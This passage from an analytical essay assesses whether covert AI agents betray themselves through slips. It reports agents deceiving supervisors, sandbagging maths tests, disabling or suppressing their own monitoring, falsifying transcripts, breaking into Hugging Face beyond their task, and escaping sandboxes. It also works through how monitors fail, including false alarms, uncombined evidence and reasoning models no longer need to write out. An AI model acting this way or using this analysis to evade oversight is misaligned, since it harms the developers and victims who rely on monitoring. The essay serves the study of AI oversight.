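*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied longer interactions in which the AI agent was not told to deceive. The agent worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, such as estimating the market and planning a launch. A second model supervised it and could send work back, with up to three attempts per task. Random events, such as the loss of research data or a demand from investors, added pressure. Afterwards, a third model read the full history and marked each exchange it judged deceptive.

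The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times. The share of exchanges marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3, with o3 at 41% and GPT-4o at 64%. Most of the deception was making things up. Some models drifted from their instructions and eventually fabricated information unless the supervisor corrected them, a pattern the researchers call a chain of deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept citing documents wrongly after repeated warnings, while claiming to have "internalized" the requirement.

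At these rates, a long job will almost certainly contain a visible deception. If each exchange carried an independent 21% risk, even Claude Sonnet 4 would complete 14 exchanges without one only about 4% of the time. The supervisor wasn't given a list of lies, but it trusted the more deceptive models less. Bad work could also have lowered its trust, so this doesn't prove that it recognised the lies.

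The study also bears on Goertzel's idea that lies become hard to maintain because they have to be consistent with one another. Reading the whole history turned up only 7.1% more deception than judging single steps after each event. Most of the lies an auditor could find were therefore visible almost immediately, perhaps because these agents were mostly covering gaps in their work and had no larger plan to protect.

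### Was it unreliability that gave them away?

These results seem to show that unreliable agents get caught, as the argument predicts. DeepMind's tests support this best. The models could manage single steps but not sequences, and the steps they left undone included removing evidence that would have exposed them to anyone who checked the record.

Apollo's tests are weaker evidence that unreliable agents tend to be caught than they seem, because their scenarios were so short. In Meinke's main example, the model reads some data, finds a message about monitoring, turns the monitoring off and then pursues its goal. If that takes five covert steps, each with a 1% chance of exposure, the watchers would catch the agent only about 5% of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, they would need about a 28% chance of exposure at each step.

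Small errors adding up over a long plan can't produce a rate like that. These models were caught because they wrote down their intentions, which can reveal a plan at its first step. Arithmetic errors and broken commands become rarer gradually as models improve, but the habit of writing plans down could fade quickly, and the advantage with it, if developers penalised it or if models no longer needed to write in order to think.

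Even then, agents' written reasoning didn't always reveal their scheming. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, including o1 and o4-mini, in 400 scenarios, where earlier studies had used a few dozen at most. They found that the reasoning could reveal scheming before an agent acted, but some agents acted covertly without any sign of it in their reasoning. In several closed models, monitoring only the actions increased scheming. They suggest that partial monitoring can become one more obstacle for an agent to plan around instead of a deterrent.

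All of these tests had far fewer covert steps than the hundreds used in the argument's arithmetic. LH-Deception was the longest, with at most 42 exchanges, and its agents had no single plan that one discovery would have ended. The tests therefore confirm that models of the time left obvious signs, but provide little evidence on whether small risks accumulate over a long plan as (1 − h)^n predicts.

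### The tendency may have come before the skill

A more worrying reading is that models began to scheme before they were good at it, which would make the early ones easier to catch than later ones. In an interview recorded in September 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hobbhahn said that very strong forms of scheming had not appeared because the models weren't capable enough. He expected training on longer tasks to turn vague preferences into firmer goals, and to reward deception whenever it went unnoticed.

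Later results on skill fit this reading. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of sabotaging AI research and outperformed people. Nine months earlier, DeepMind had found that the best models failed three of its five stealth tests. The tests were different, so they don't measure how much models improved, but models clearly could no longer be relied on to fail a short covert task.

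The results on models' tendency to scheme are less clear. Apollo found low rates of covert deception and sabotage in GPT-5.4, and no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol carried a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. So bad behaviour did not rise steadily with skill. But Apollo asks whether the decline in visible misbehaviour means that models are becoming better aligned, or only better at doing what they believe earns a reward.

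Early tests also had to make monitoring extremely obvious, because models would not otherwise have reasoned about it, as Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) explains. Recent models reason unprompted about the purpose of a task and who might be watching. This gives them a better chance of avoiding mistakes and makes them harder to test. According to Apollo Research's summary of his testimony, Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

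If the tendency did come first, an early catch still shows that a model will act covertly under some conditions, which gives developers a reason to look for the cause. But it doesn't guarantee that they will catch a later model in the same way.

### Or was it role-play?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute question whether the tests showed scheming at all. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to succeed with a chimpanzee of his own, recorded every exchange with it and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs.

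They criticise the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing results in exaggerated terms. One example is GPT-4's false claim to have a vision disability. A researcher suggested the website for hiring a person and did the browsing, and the full prompts are not public. Another is a study of cheating at chess that counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might have been bad moves.

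Their main objection to tests like Apollo's is that the model may just be obeying instructions. If a prompt tells it to pursue one goal at all costs and a document then reveals another, it has to choose between them. A model told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming. They also compare models to actors, since playing a gangster convincingly on stage is not evidence of how an actor behaves at home.

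Part of this is undisputed. Apollo said from the start that its scenarios were not meant to be realistic, and treated them as proof that models could reason their way to scheming. It later conceded that its tests make a model's ability to scheme hard to separate from its tendency to scheme, so a model that schemes in 70% of runs isn't necessarily more capable of it than one that schemes in 30%. Ruan and colleagues found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming, as the instruction-following reading predicts, but some scheming remained when they removed the goal and the other pressures.

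Apollo's best answer is the maths test. In one version, Apollo gave the models no goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus still underperformed to avoid losing their abilities. Hobbhahn describes models reasoning that they knew all ten answers and would get six wrong on purpose. Obedience can't easily explain this, because the task was to do as well as possible. It's still conceivable that the models were role-playing, since a document that threatens to remove a model's abilities reads like the start of a familiar story.

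Google DeepMind's later tests of Gemini 3 and 3.1 give the critics considerable support. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, or up to 8% when the testers tried to provoke it. Much of it occurred because the models recognised the scenario as fiction and played along, and much of the rest because they were too eager to reach a goal. In one scenario, removing a threat to wipe the model reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. In tasks using DeepMind's own real code, no Gemini model schemed unless the researchers added prompts to encourage it.

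In these tests, Gemini usually behaved better when it suspected it was being tested. Sometimes it behaved worse, because it concluded that the test was of its ability to deceive and that it should pass. Test awareness can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of scheming, so we can't correct for it just by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

Calling bad behaviour role-play doesn't make it harmless either. Replying to readers, one of the Gemini researchers wrote that if a few phrases can trigger bad behaviour, that sensitivity is effectively a misalignment problem, because nobody will avoid every such phrase. If an agent turns off monitoring, the monitoring is off whether or not the agent was playing a part. Operators also can't see an agent's intent, as OpenAI found with the coding agents that weakened its monitoring in 2026.

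A model role-playing a villain has no reason to avoid writing down the villain's thoughts, and stating the plan openly may be part of the performance. If the models were role-playing, the written confessions in Apollo's tests would be poor evidence that a model with a real reason to hide its plan would also write it down. Role-play probably explains many of the dramatic cases, such as the forged contract. It is a weaker explanation for the underperformance in maths, which was also among the hardest behaviours to detect.

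### Counting the cases that nobody caught

Outside controlled tests, people know only about the covert acts that somebody caught. Twenty known cases could come from 20 attempts, all caught, or from 2,000 attempts, 1% of them caught. The number of known cases, however large, can't show what share of attempts was caught.

This selection also distorts what the typical case looks like. Suppose half of all covert agents are clumsy and get caught 80% of the time, while the other half are skilled and get caught 5% of the time. Then 94% of the known cases would involve clumsy agents, and anyone who saw only those cases would get the impression that AI agents scheme badly, even though half of them do it well.

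Apollo's tests avoid part of the problem, because the researchers knew about every run and could check what had happened to the files, whatever the model said. They could measure how often models acted covertly, but not how often someone would have noticed, because the people monitoring the model were fictional. Where researchers rely on reading the model's reasoning or on another model's judgement, some covert acts may go uncounted. Xu and colleagues' rates, for example, include only what their auditor marked.

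The choice of scenarios can also introduce selection bias. Ruan and colleagues tried each candidate scenario on four models, with a goal and a hint, and kept it only if at least one model schemed. If each model schemed at random in 5% of runs, at least one of the four would scheme in about 19% of scenarios, and the average rate within those would be 27%. Rerunning the selected scenarios would remove this effect if it were due only to chance, but not if some scenarios are more tempting than others. Ruan and colleagues built the set to compare conditions, and it is good for that, but it can't show how often agents scheme in general.

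The overlap between two independent reviewers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many covert acts both missed. If one finds 20 acts, the other finds 15, and ten of these are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so they have missed about five. But this assumes that every act is equally easy to find. If some acts are well hidden and therefore hard for both reviewers to see, the true number is higher.

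Researchers can directly measure the share of covert attempts that get caught only if they know about every attempt. DeepMind's stealth tests meet this condition because the researchers assign a forbidden task in each run and count successes as well as failures. Researchers can mix such runs with honest ones and give them all to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the reviewers catch 150 of 200 covert runs, the catch rate is 75%, give or take about six percentage points. The honest runs are needed to measure false alarms, since reviewers could catch every covert run by flagging everything.

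Tests that order an agent to act covertly probably overstate the share of attempts that would be caught if the agent acted on its own. An agent under orders tries in every run, including unpromising ones, while one acting on its own could wait for a run in which nobody seemed to be checking. The tests are still a much better guide to change over time than a list of incidents. Anthropic's trials of covert side tasks, for example, count the attempts that succeeded, which never appear on such a list.

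## Is one catch enough?

The argument's fourth premise is that one noticed slip is enough to stop a covert plan. But the catch probability q also depends on whether the watchers recognise what the slip means and act in time. If they notice 90% of slips, recognise what half of those mean, and act in time on half of the ones they recognise, q is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%.

A developer who knows only how often its monitor raises a flag might take q to be 90%. A 50-step plan by an agent that slips at 2% of its steps would then escape 40% of the time. With q at 22.5%, it would escape 80% of the time. A better monitor that noticed 99% of slips would raise q only to 24.8%, but if the watchers recognised 90% of the signs they noticed, q would rise to 40.5%.

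The watchers can also make the same mistake every time. Suppose they notice ten slips and have an independent 50% chance of understanding each one. They misread all ten about once in a thousand cases. But if they have already decided that such slips are bugs, they will probably misread the tenth for the same reason as the first, and the chance of misreading all ten could be as high as 50%. A long plan then no longer gives the watchers many separate chances, which was supposed to be their advantage.

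### False alarms

Even careful reviewers may dismiss a real alarm, because nearly all the alarms they check are false. Suppose agents carry out a million runs, of which ten are covert, and a monitor catches 90% of the covert runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, reviewers spend about 500 hours on false alarms and four and a half hours on real ones.

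The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about software that detects network intrusions, concluding that false alarms limit it more than missed intrusions do. The numbers at AI companies are now much larger than a million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one review of old records. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of that many transcripts would raise about 481,000 false alarms.

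OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, says that when monitoring flags an agent, somebody should review the agent's actions, but the flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. The guide adds that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

A more sensitive monitor can lower q. Suppose the developer adjusts the monitor so that it flags 99% of covert runs but also 1% of honest ones. Reviewers then get about 10,000 alarms, of which ten are real. If they become so used to false alarms that they recognise only a quarter of the real ones, q falls from 22.5% to 12.4%.

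Even when only one alarm in 112 is real, pausing the agent at every alarm is worthwhile if a covert run does more harm than 112 pauses, which it easily could. A second monitor that is as good as the first and checks only the flagged runs would flag about 8 of the 9 covert runs and only one of the thousand honest ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. This requires the two monitors to make independent mistakes. If the same innocent behaviour triggers both, most of the false alarms remain.

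### How weak signs add up

A monitor can combine several signs before deciding whether an agent is acting covertly. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that takes in evidence one observation at a time and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. A monitor using this test keeps a running score. At each step, it calculates how likely the agent's behaviour would be if the agent were covert and if it were honest, then adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to the score.

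Suppose that honest agents retry a refused command in 10% of their steps, and covert agents do so in 14.5%. A retry adds ln(0.145/0.10), or 0.37, to the score, and any other step subtracts 0.05. One retry is very weak evidence, since honest agents often retry too. Over many steps, however, a covert agent's score rises by an average of 0.01 per step, while an honest agent's score tends to fall.

That average rise is D, the evidence per step. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm bound, the largest share of honest runs that the developer is willing to flag by mistake. A covert agent therefore triggers the alarm after about

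ln(1/α) / D

steps. With α at 1/1,000 and D at 0.01, that is 6.9/0.01, or about 690 steps.

Under this formula, a large cut in false alarms takes relatively few extra steps, because α appears only inside a logarithm. In the earlier example, an α of 1/1,000 would still allow about 1,000 false alarms in a million runs. Cutting that to ten requires an α of 1/100,000, and the test then takes about 1,150 steps, two thirds more than before.

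Weak evidence adds up slowly, though. A covert plan of 50 steps would raise the score by only 0.5 on average, far below the 6.9 needed for an alarm. If the agent retried at 12.25% of its steps, halving the difference from an honest agent, D would fall to about a quarter and the alarm would take about 2,600 steps. A flag from the monitor in the earlier example is 900 times as likely in a covert run as in an honest one, so it would add 6.8 at once, as much as 680 steps of counting retries.

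The test also depends on someone combining the evidence from all the agents into one score. Twenty agents that share a plan and take 50 steps each produce 1,000 steps of evidence in total, enough for a combined score of 10. A developer who scores them separately sees twenty scores of about 0.5, none of which raises an alarm. The same problem occurs in human organizations when different teams each notice one odd thing and nobody puts the observations together.

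No one has a good way to measure D either. D depends on how covert agents behave, and a developer would need records of covert runs to learn that. Tests that order an agent to act covertly can give only a rough estimate.

### A break-in that gave several warnings

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

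In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

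OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to follow what the company's staff saw and did:

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Agents went on using the board through June |
| June 27 | A security alert about network activity | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
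| July 4–5 | A server outage, then another alert | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it, and let the tests resume on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
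| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The break-in peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed signs at least three times before it began, the first more than six weeks earlier.

The July 5 response was a catch of a sort, and it shows why one may not be enough. Staff removed what they had found, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to cheat. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. After July 20 OpenAI went much further, blocking the test altogether and, on July 25, stopping all training and use of the research model.

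People inside the company knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Nobody was combining the evidence into a single score, as Wald's test requires. One team had seen agents sending each other messages, another had seen strange network traffic, and a third had a broken server.

It is harder to say why the staff on call in June let the run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that the company's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have misunderstood what they saw, or understood it and thought it harmless. Signs of hacking are also weak evidence of misbehavior in a hacking test. Network scanning would be alarming from an agent with an ordinary coding job, but when the task is to break into software, a misbehaving agent might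 be only twice as likely to do it as an obedient one.

Three missed chances are also less damning than they sound. If the staff had a 50% chance of recognising each sign and then a 50% chance of acting on it in time, they would still miss all three 42% of the time. The incident is therefore compatible with quite a wide range of values for q.

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to act against it, shutting out the remaining agents on July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert. Most of the agents were already gone by then. Many, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected outside process probably ended their runs, so the biggest interruption to the attack may have been an accident.

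### Whom were the agents trying to fool?

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote and did, and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsified entries they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. This matters to anyone who rechecks stored records, as Bejtlich recommended for network intrusions.

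OpenAI's more reassuring report states that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

The agents' reasons for tampering limit what we can learn from it about concealment. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the intended way. Whenever they explained why they wanted to alter the records, their aim was to fool this scorer, not a person. OpenAI's scorer actually checked only the final answer, and many of the agents had worked out the right answers days earlier.

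According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but their reasoning showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people. Many wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that other agents were joining in, then decided to continue. The incident is therefore better evidence of how well people were monitoring the agents than of whether they would detect a plan the agents were hiding from them.

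This case does offer some evidence about whether large groups of agents keep secrets. In Grimes's model of conspiracies, each extra participant is another person who might talk. Some agents refused to join the attack because they thought it was wrong, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If the participants had been 1,200 humans, someone would very likely have spoken up. The agents had no obvious way to report what they saw, and some thought reporting wasn't their job, so developers might get more warnings if they gave agents a channel for them.

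The investigation also shows how hard recognition becomes at this scale. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the researchers had to use agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Those agents made errors that went uncorrected for some time, and they often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers did not notice them lying but could not rule it out, because the same model had taken part in the attack.

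### Many signs, and no rescue

People who trust the argument from unreliability can point to how many signs the agents left. The agents overloaded a server until it failed, set off network alerts, and described what they were doing in their written reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight to find this kind of behaviour. Even so, the evidence was available, and reading it would not have required new technology.

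Sceptics can reply that the signs did not prevent the harm. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of this only about a week later. If its staff could not stop agents that barely tried to hide from them, they would presumably have done worse against agents that tried to hide.

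Both readings are right but incomplete, and the sceptical one matters more for safety. The incident supports the premise that agents leave signs, but it is strong evidence against the premise that noticing one sign is enough.

It is also weaker evidence than it first seems that unreliability gets agents caught. The outage was a slip, because the agents overloaded a server they needed. But the network traffic and the unusual account activity were unavoidable traces, which the agents would have left even if they had carried out every step perfectly. OpenAI finally caught the agents through a trace of this kind.

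### Acting in time

The last part of q depends on how quickly people respond compared with how quickly the agents act. On July 11, agents became able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers about 11 and a half hours after the first confirmed leak from those servers. They downloaded the source code 44 hours after that leak. OpenAI took more than eight days to respond. A response within a few hours would have prevented most of the damage, and one within a day would still have protected the source code.

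Even on July 19, when staff did respond to an alert, the agents kept working for five and a half hours before the runs began to stop. They read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. That response was not especially slow by the standards of computer security, but agents can do a lot in that time.

OpenAI has since tightened its deadlines. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. For these alerts, the rule reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

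Anthropic has gone further for its test environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape from a test or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to recognise the sign before the program acts. But every false alarm ends an honest task. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would end a thousand of every million honest tasks, which a developer can probably accept in tests but might not in a product that customers pay for.

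Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew a similar lesson from the summer's incidents. He warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" will not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

### Other catches in 2026

The time before detection varied widely between the year's known incidents:

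| Incident | First known act | When the responsible organisation found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | April | July 23 | about three months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the quickest discovery, after its agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, but its general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, which was again an unavoidable trace. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an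 hour of the alert.

This agent did try to deceive people. When somebody questioned its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious of it and opened it only inside a secure environment. AISI admits that several cases were close calls and depended on people being vigilant.

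The false-alarm problem hardly arises in a test like this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and went out of scope in nine of them, about one in five. Even a crude monitor that caught 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones would have raised about nine true alarms and six false ones across all 122 runs. Axelsson's argument applies to the enormous volume of ordinary use, and it doesn't justify leaving a small, dangerous test unmonitored. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that the lack of it was the common failure in the summer's incidents.

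The longest delay for a single act involved a much weaker model. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

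The false tip did no known damage, because it was marked as spam and never reached a detective, without anyone needing to recognise that an AI had written it. But the tip was a single form on one website, so Anthropic had nothing else to notice, and the company took more than ten weeks to find it. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a one-step plan gives the watchers one chance to catch it.

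Anthropic acted faster once it started looking. It began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and stopped all such tests that day, but the earliest incidents had happened in April.

In two cases at OpenAI in October, coding agents weakened the monitoring of their own work. The cases show that one part of q can succeed while another fails. In the first, according to Help Net Security, the monitor kept recording its findings, but an agent had suppressed the alerts, so no human heard about the findings or could recognise what they meant. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that summons the security team immediately.

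### When the innocent explanation is partly true

Each of these incidents has an innocent explanation, and most of these explanations are at least partly correct, which makes covert action much harder to recognise. Karnofsky expected observers to blame bugs for an AI's odd behaviour, and in 2026 there usually was a bug.

At OpenAI, the bug was in the test, ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were also unusually unrestrained. In later experiments with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. One can fairly describe the incident as the result of giving persistent agents impossible tasks and few safeguards.

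Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed without going beyond its task, and nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." But AISI notes that in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to solve it as intended. Apollo's Hobbhahn told the magazine that similar behaviour at several companies suggests the problem is stubborn and not specific to one company's training.

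Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the company attributes most of its recent cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly thinks the behaviour in October might be a "benign" form of over-persistence. One agent had been told not to send messages and applied this to the safety alerts as well, and the other was copying a reference design that had no monitor.

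A sign can be important even if it has an innocent cause. OpenAI's staff treated the events of July 5 as a flaw in a server. They correctly identified and fixed the flaw, but overlooked the agents that had spent weeks looking for such flaws and would look for another. Finding a bug tends to end an investigation because it explains what happened and gives people something to repair. The reviewers Mowshowitz worried about, who see agents cut corners every day, are especially likely to stop there.

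Innocent explanations also fit some actions better than others. A misread instruction can explain why an agent removed a monitor, but it explains less well why the agent falsely said it hadn't when the user asked directly. The false answer could still be an honest mistake, since agents often misreport their own work, but the innocent explanation then requires two mistakes instead of one.

Developers can learn more about a single case by rerunning it. OpenAI plans to restart its agents from the same point many times and to build pairs of tests that show whether they avoid monitoring in particular. Suppose that under the same ambiguous instruction, agents remove a safety monitor in 20 of 100 reruns and an unrelated component in 19. They are probably just reading the instruction carelessly. If they remove the unrelated component in only 2, carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

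## How does the advantage shrink as agents become more reliable?

Take a covert plan of 200 steps by an agent that slips at 1% of them, with watchers who catch half of its slips. The exposure rate is 0.5% per step, and the plan stays hidden 37% of the time. If the agent then becomes ten times more careful, the odds depend on how good the watchers are by that time:

| Slip rate (e) | Catch probability (q) | Still hidden after 200 steps |
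|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 82% |

Watchers who stay as good as they were now expose about one plan in ten, where they used to expose nearly two in three.

The chance of noticing each slip, q, may fall as agents become more reliable. A more careful agent probably stops making its crudest slips first, and the remaining ones are harder to notice. Reviewers also get less practice, and someone who has checked a thousand runs without finding anything may well read the next one less closely. So q could quite possibly fall to 5%.

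If the developer instead invests in monitoring until it catches 90% of slips, it exposes 16% of plans, compared with 10% before the investment and 63% originally. Even perfect monitoring would expose only 18%. Better monitoring can't make up for a falling slip rate indefinitely, because the catch probability can't exceed 1. Watchers who catch half of all slips can at most double their catch rate, which makes up for one halving of the slip rate. Those who catch 22.5%, as in the previous section's example, can make up for a little over two halvings.

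### What a flawless agent still leaves behind

These figures leave out the unavoidable traces of the covert act itself, such as the flat readings from Gemini's sabotaged training run. Let g be the chance per step that such a trace gets the agent caught.

The agent gets through a step unexposed with probability (1 − g) × (1 − e × q), so the exposure rate is roughly g + e × q when both risks are small. With g at 0.2% and q at 50%, the 200-step plan has these odds:

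| Slip rate (e) | Hidden, no trace | Hidden, g = 0.2% | Share of catches due to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 66% | 98% |
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 100% |

However careful the agent becomes, watchers still expose a third of its plans. As slips become rarer, watchers rely less on catching mistakes and more on recognising the covert act itself, so developers would have to shift their spending towards recognition. At a slip rate of 0.1%, catching every slip instead of half would reduce the share of plans that stay hidden from 61% to 55%. Doubling g, the chance of recognising the act itself, would reduce it to 41%.

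Recognising a covert act takes a different skill from recognising a mistake. A mistake often looks odd in itself, but a well-executed covert act may look like ordinary work unless the reviewer knows what the operators authorised. Covert acts also vary greatly in how much evidence they leave. Copying a large amount of data to an outside server leaves records on several machines, whereas slightly bad research advice may leave no recognisable trace.

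Reliability alone doesn't reduce g, the chance that a step exposes the agent even when it makes no mistakes. But an agent with better judgement might choose a plan with fewer acts that attract attention, or none. If g is 0.2%, a flawless agent can take at most 52 steps if it wants a 90% chance of staying hidden, and five if it wants a 99% chance. Even a small g therefore rules out long plans for a cautious agent, but it offers little protection against short ones.

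### How soon could slips become ten times rarer?

Nobody has measured how slip rates change over time, so a projection has to rely on another trend, such as how fast agents' capabilities improve. METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the doubling time for performance in some areas at eight months. If slip rates halved every four to eight months, a tenfold fall would take about 13 to 27 months. Slip rates could fall faster or more slowly than this, because these doubling times are for the tasks agents can complete.

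| Months from now | Hidden if slips halve every 4 months | Hidden if slips halve every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 88% | 70% |
| 24 | 98% | 88% |

The table assumes a starting slip rate of 1%, a q of 50% and no trace. A trace of 0.2% would lower the 24-month figures to 66% and 59%. Most of the change comes early, and the plan becomes more likely than not to go uncaught after two to four months. A plan ten times as long would follow the same course 13 to 27 months later.

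Even if slips do follow ordinary failures, the slow end of the range may be more accurate, because ordinary failures halve only about every seven months with the falling hazard that Hamilton found.

Slips in written reasoning are an exception, because they could disappear suddenly if agents stop needing to write down their plans.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI tests leading models before their release, and its results are the closest thing to a record of these changes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

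*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI was likely to change. Jordan Taylor added a personal view that oversight was then "Not great, not terrible", and that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, either by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admitted it. But Taylor thought that overseeing AI might be easy then compared with what was coming.

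By December, AI systems were already harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make them monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

One of these properties is that models need to write to think. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in real use.

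AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in under 15% of theirs, and the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it did not name, did so in 32%.

The test conditions made success easier than it would be in most real use. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. The 45% also excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. About 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed success.

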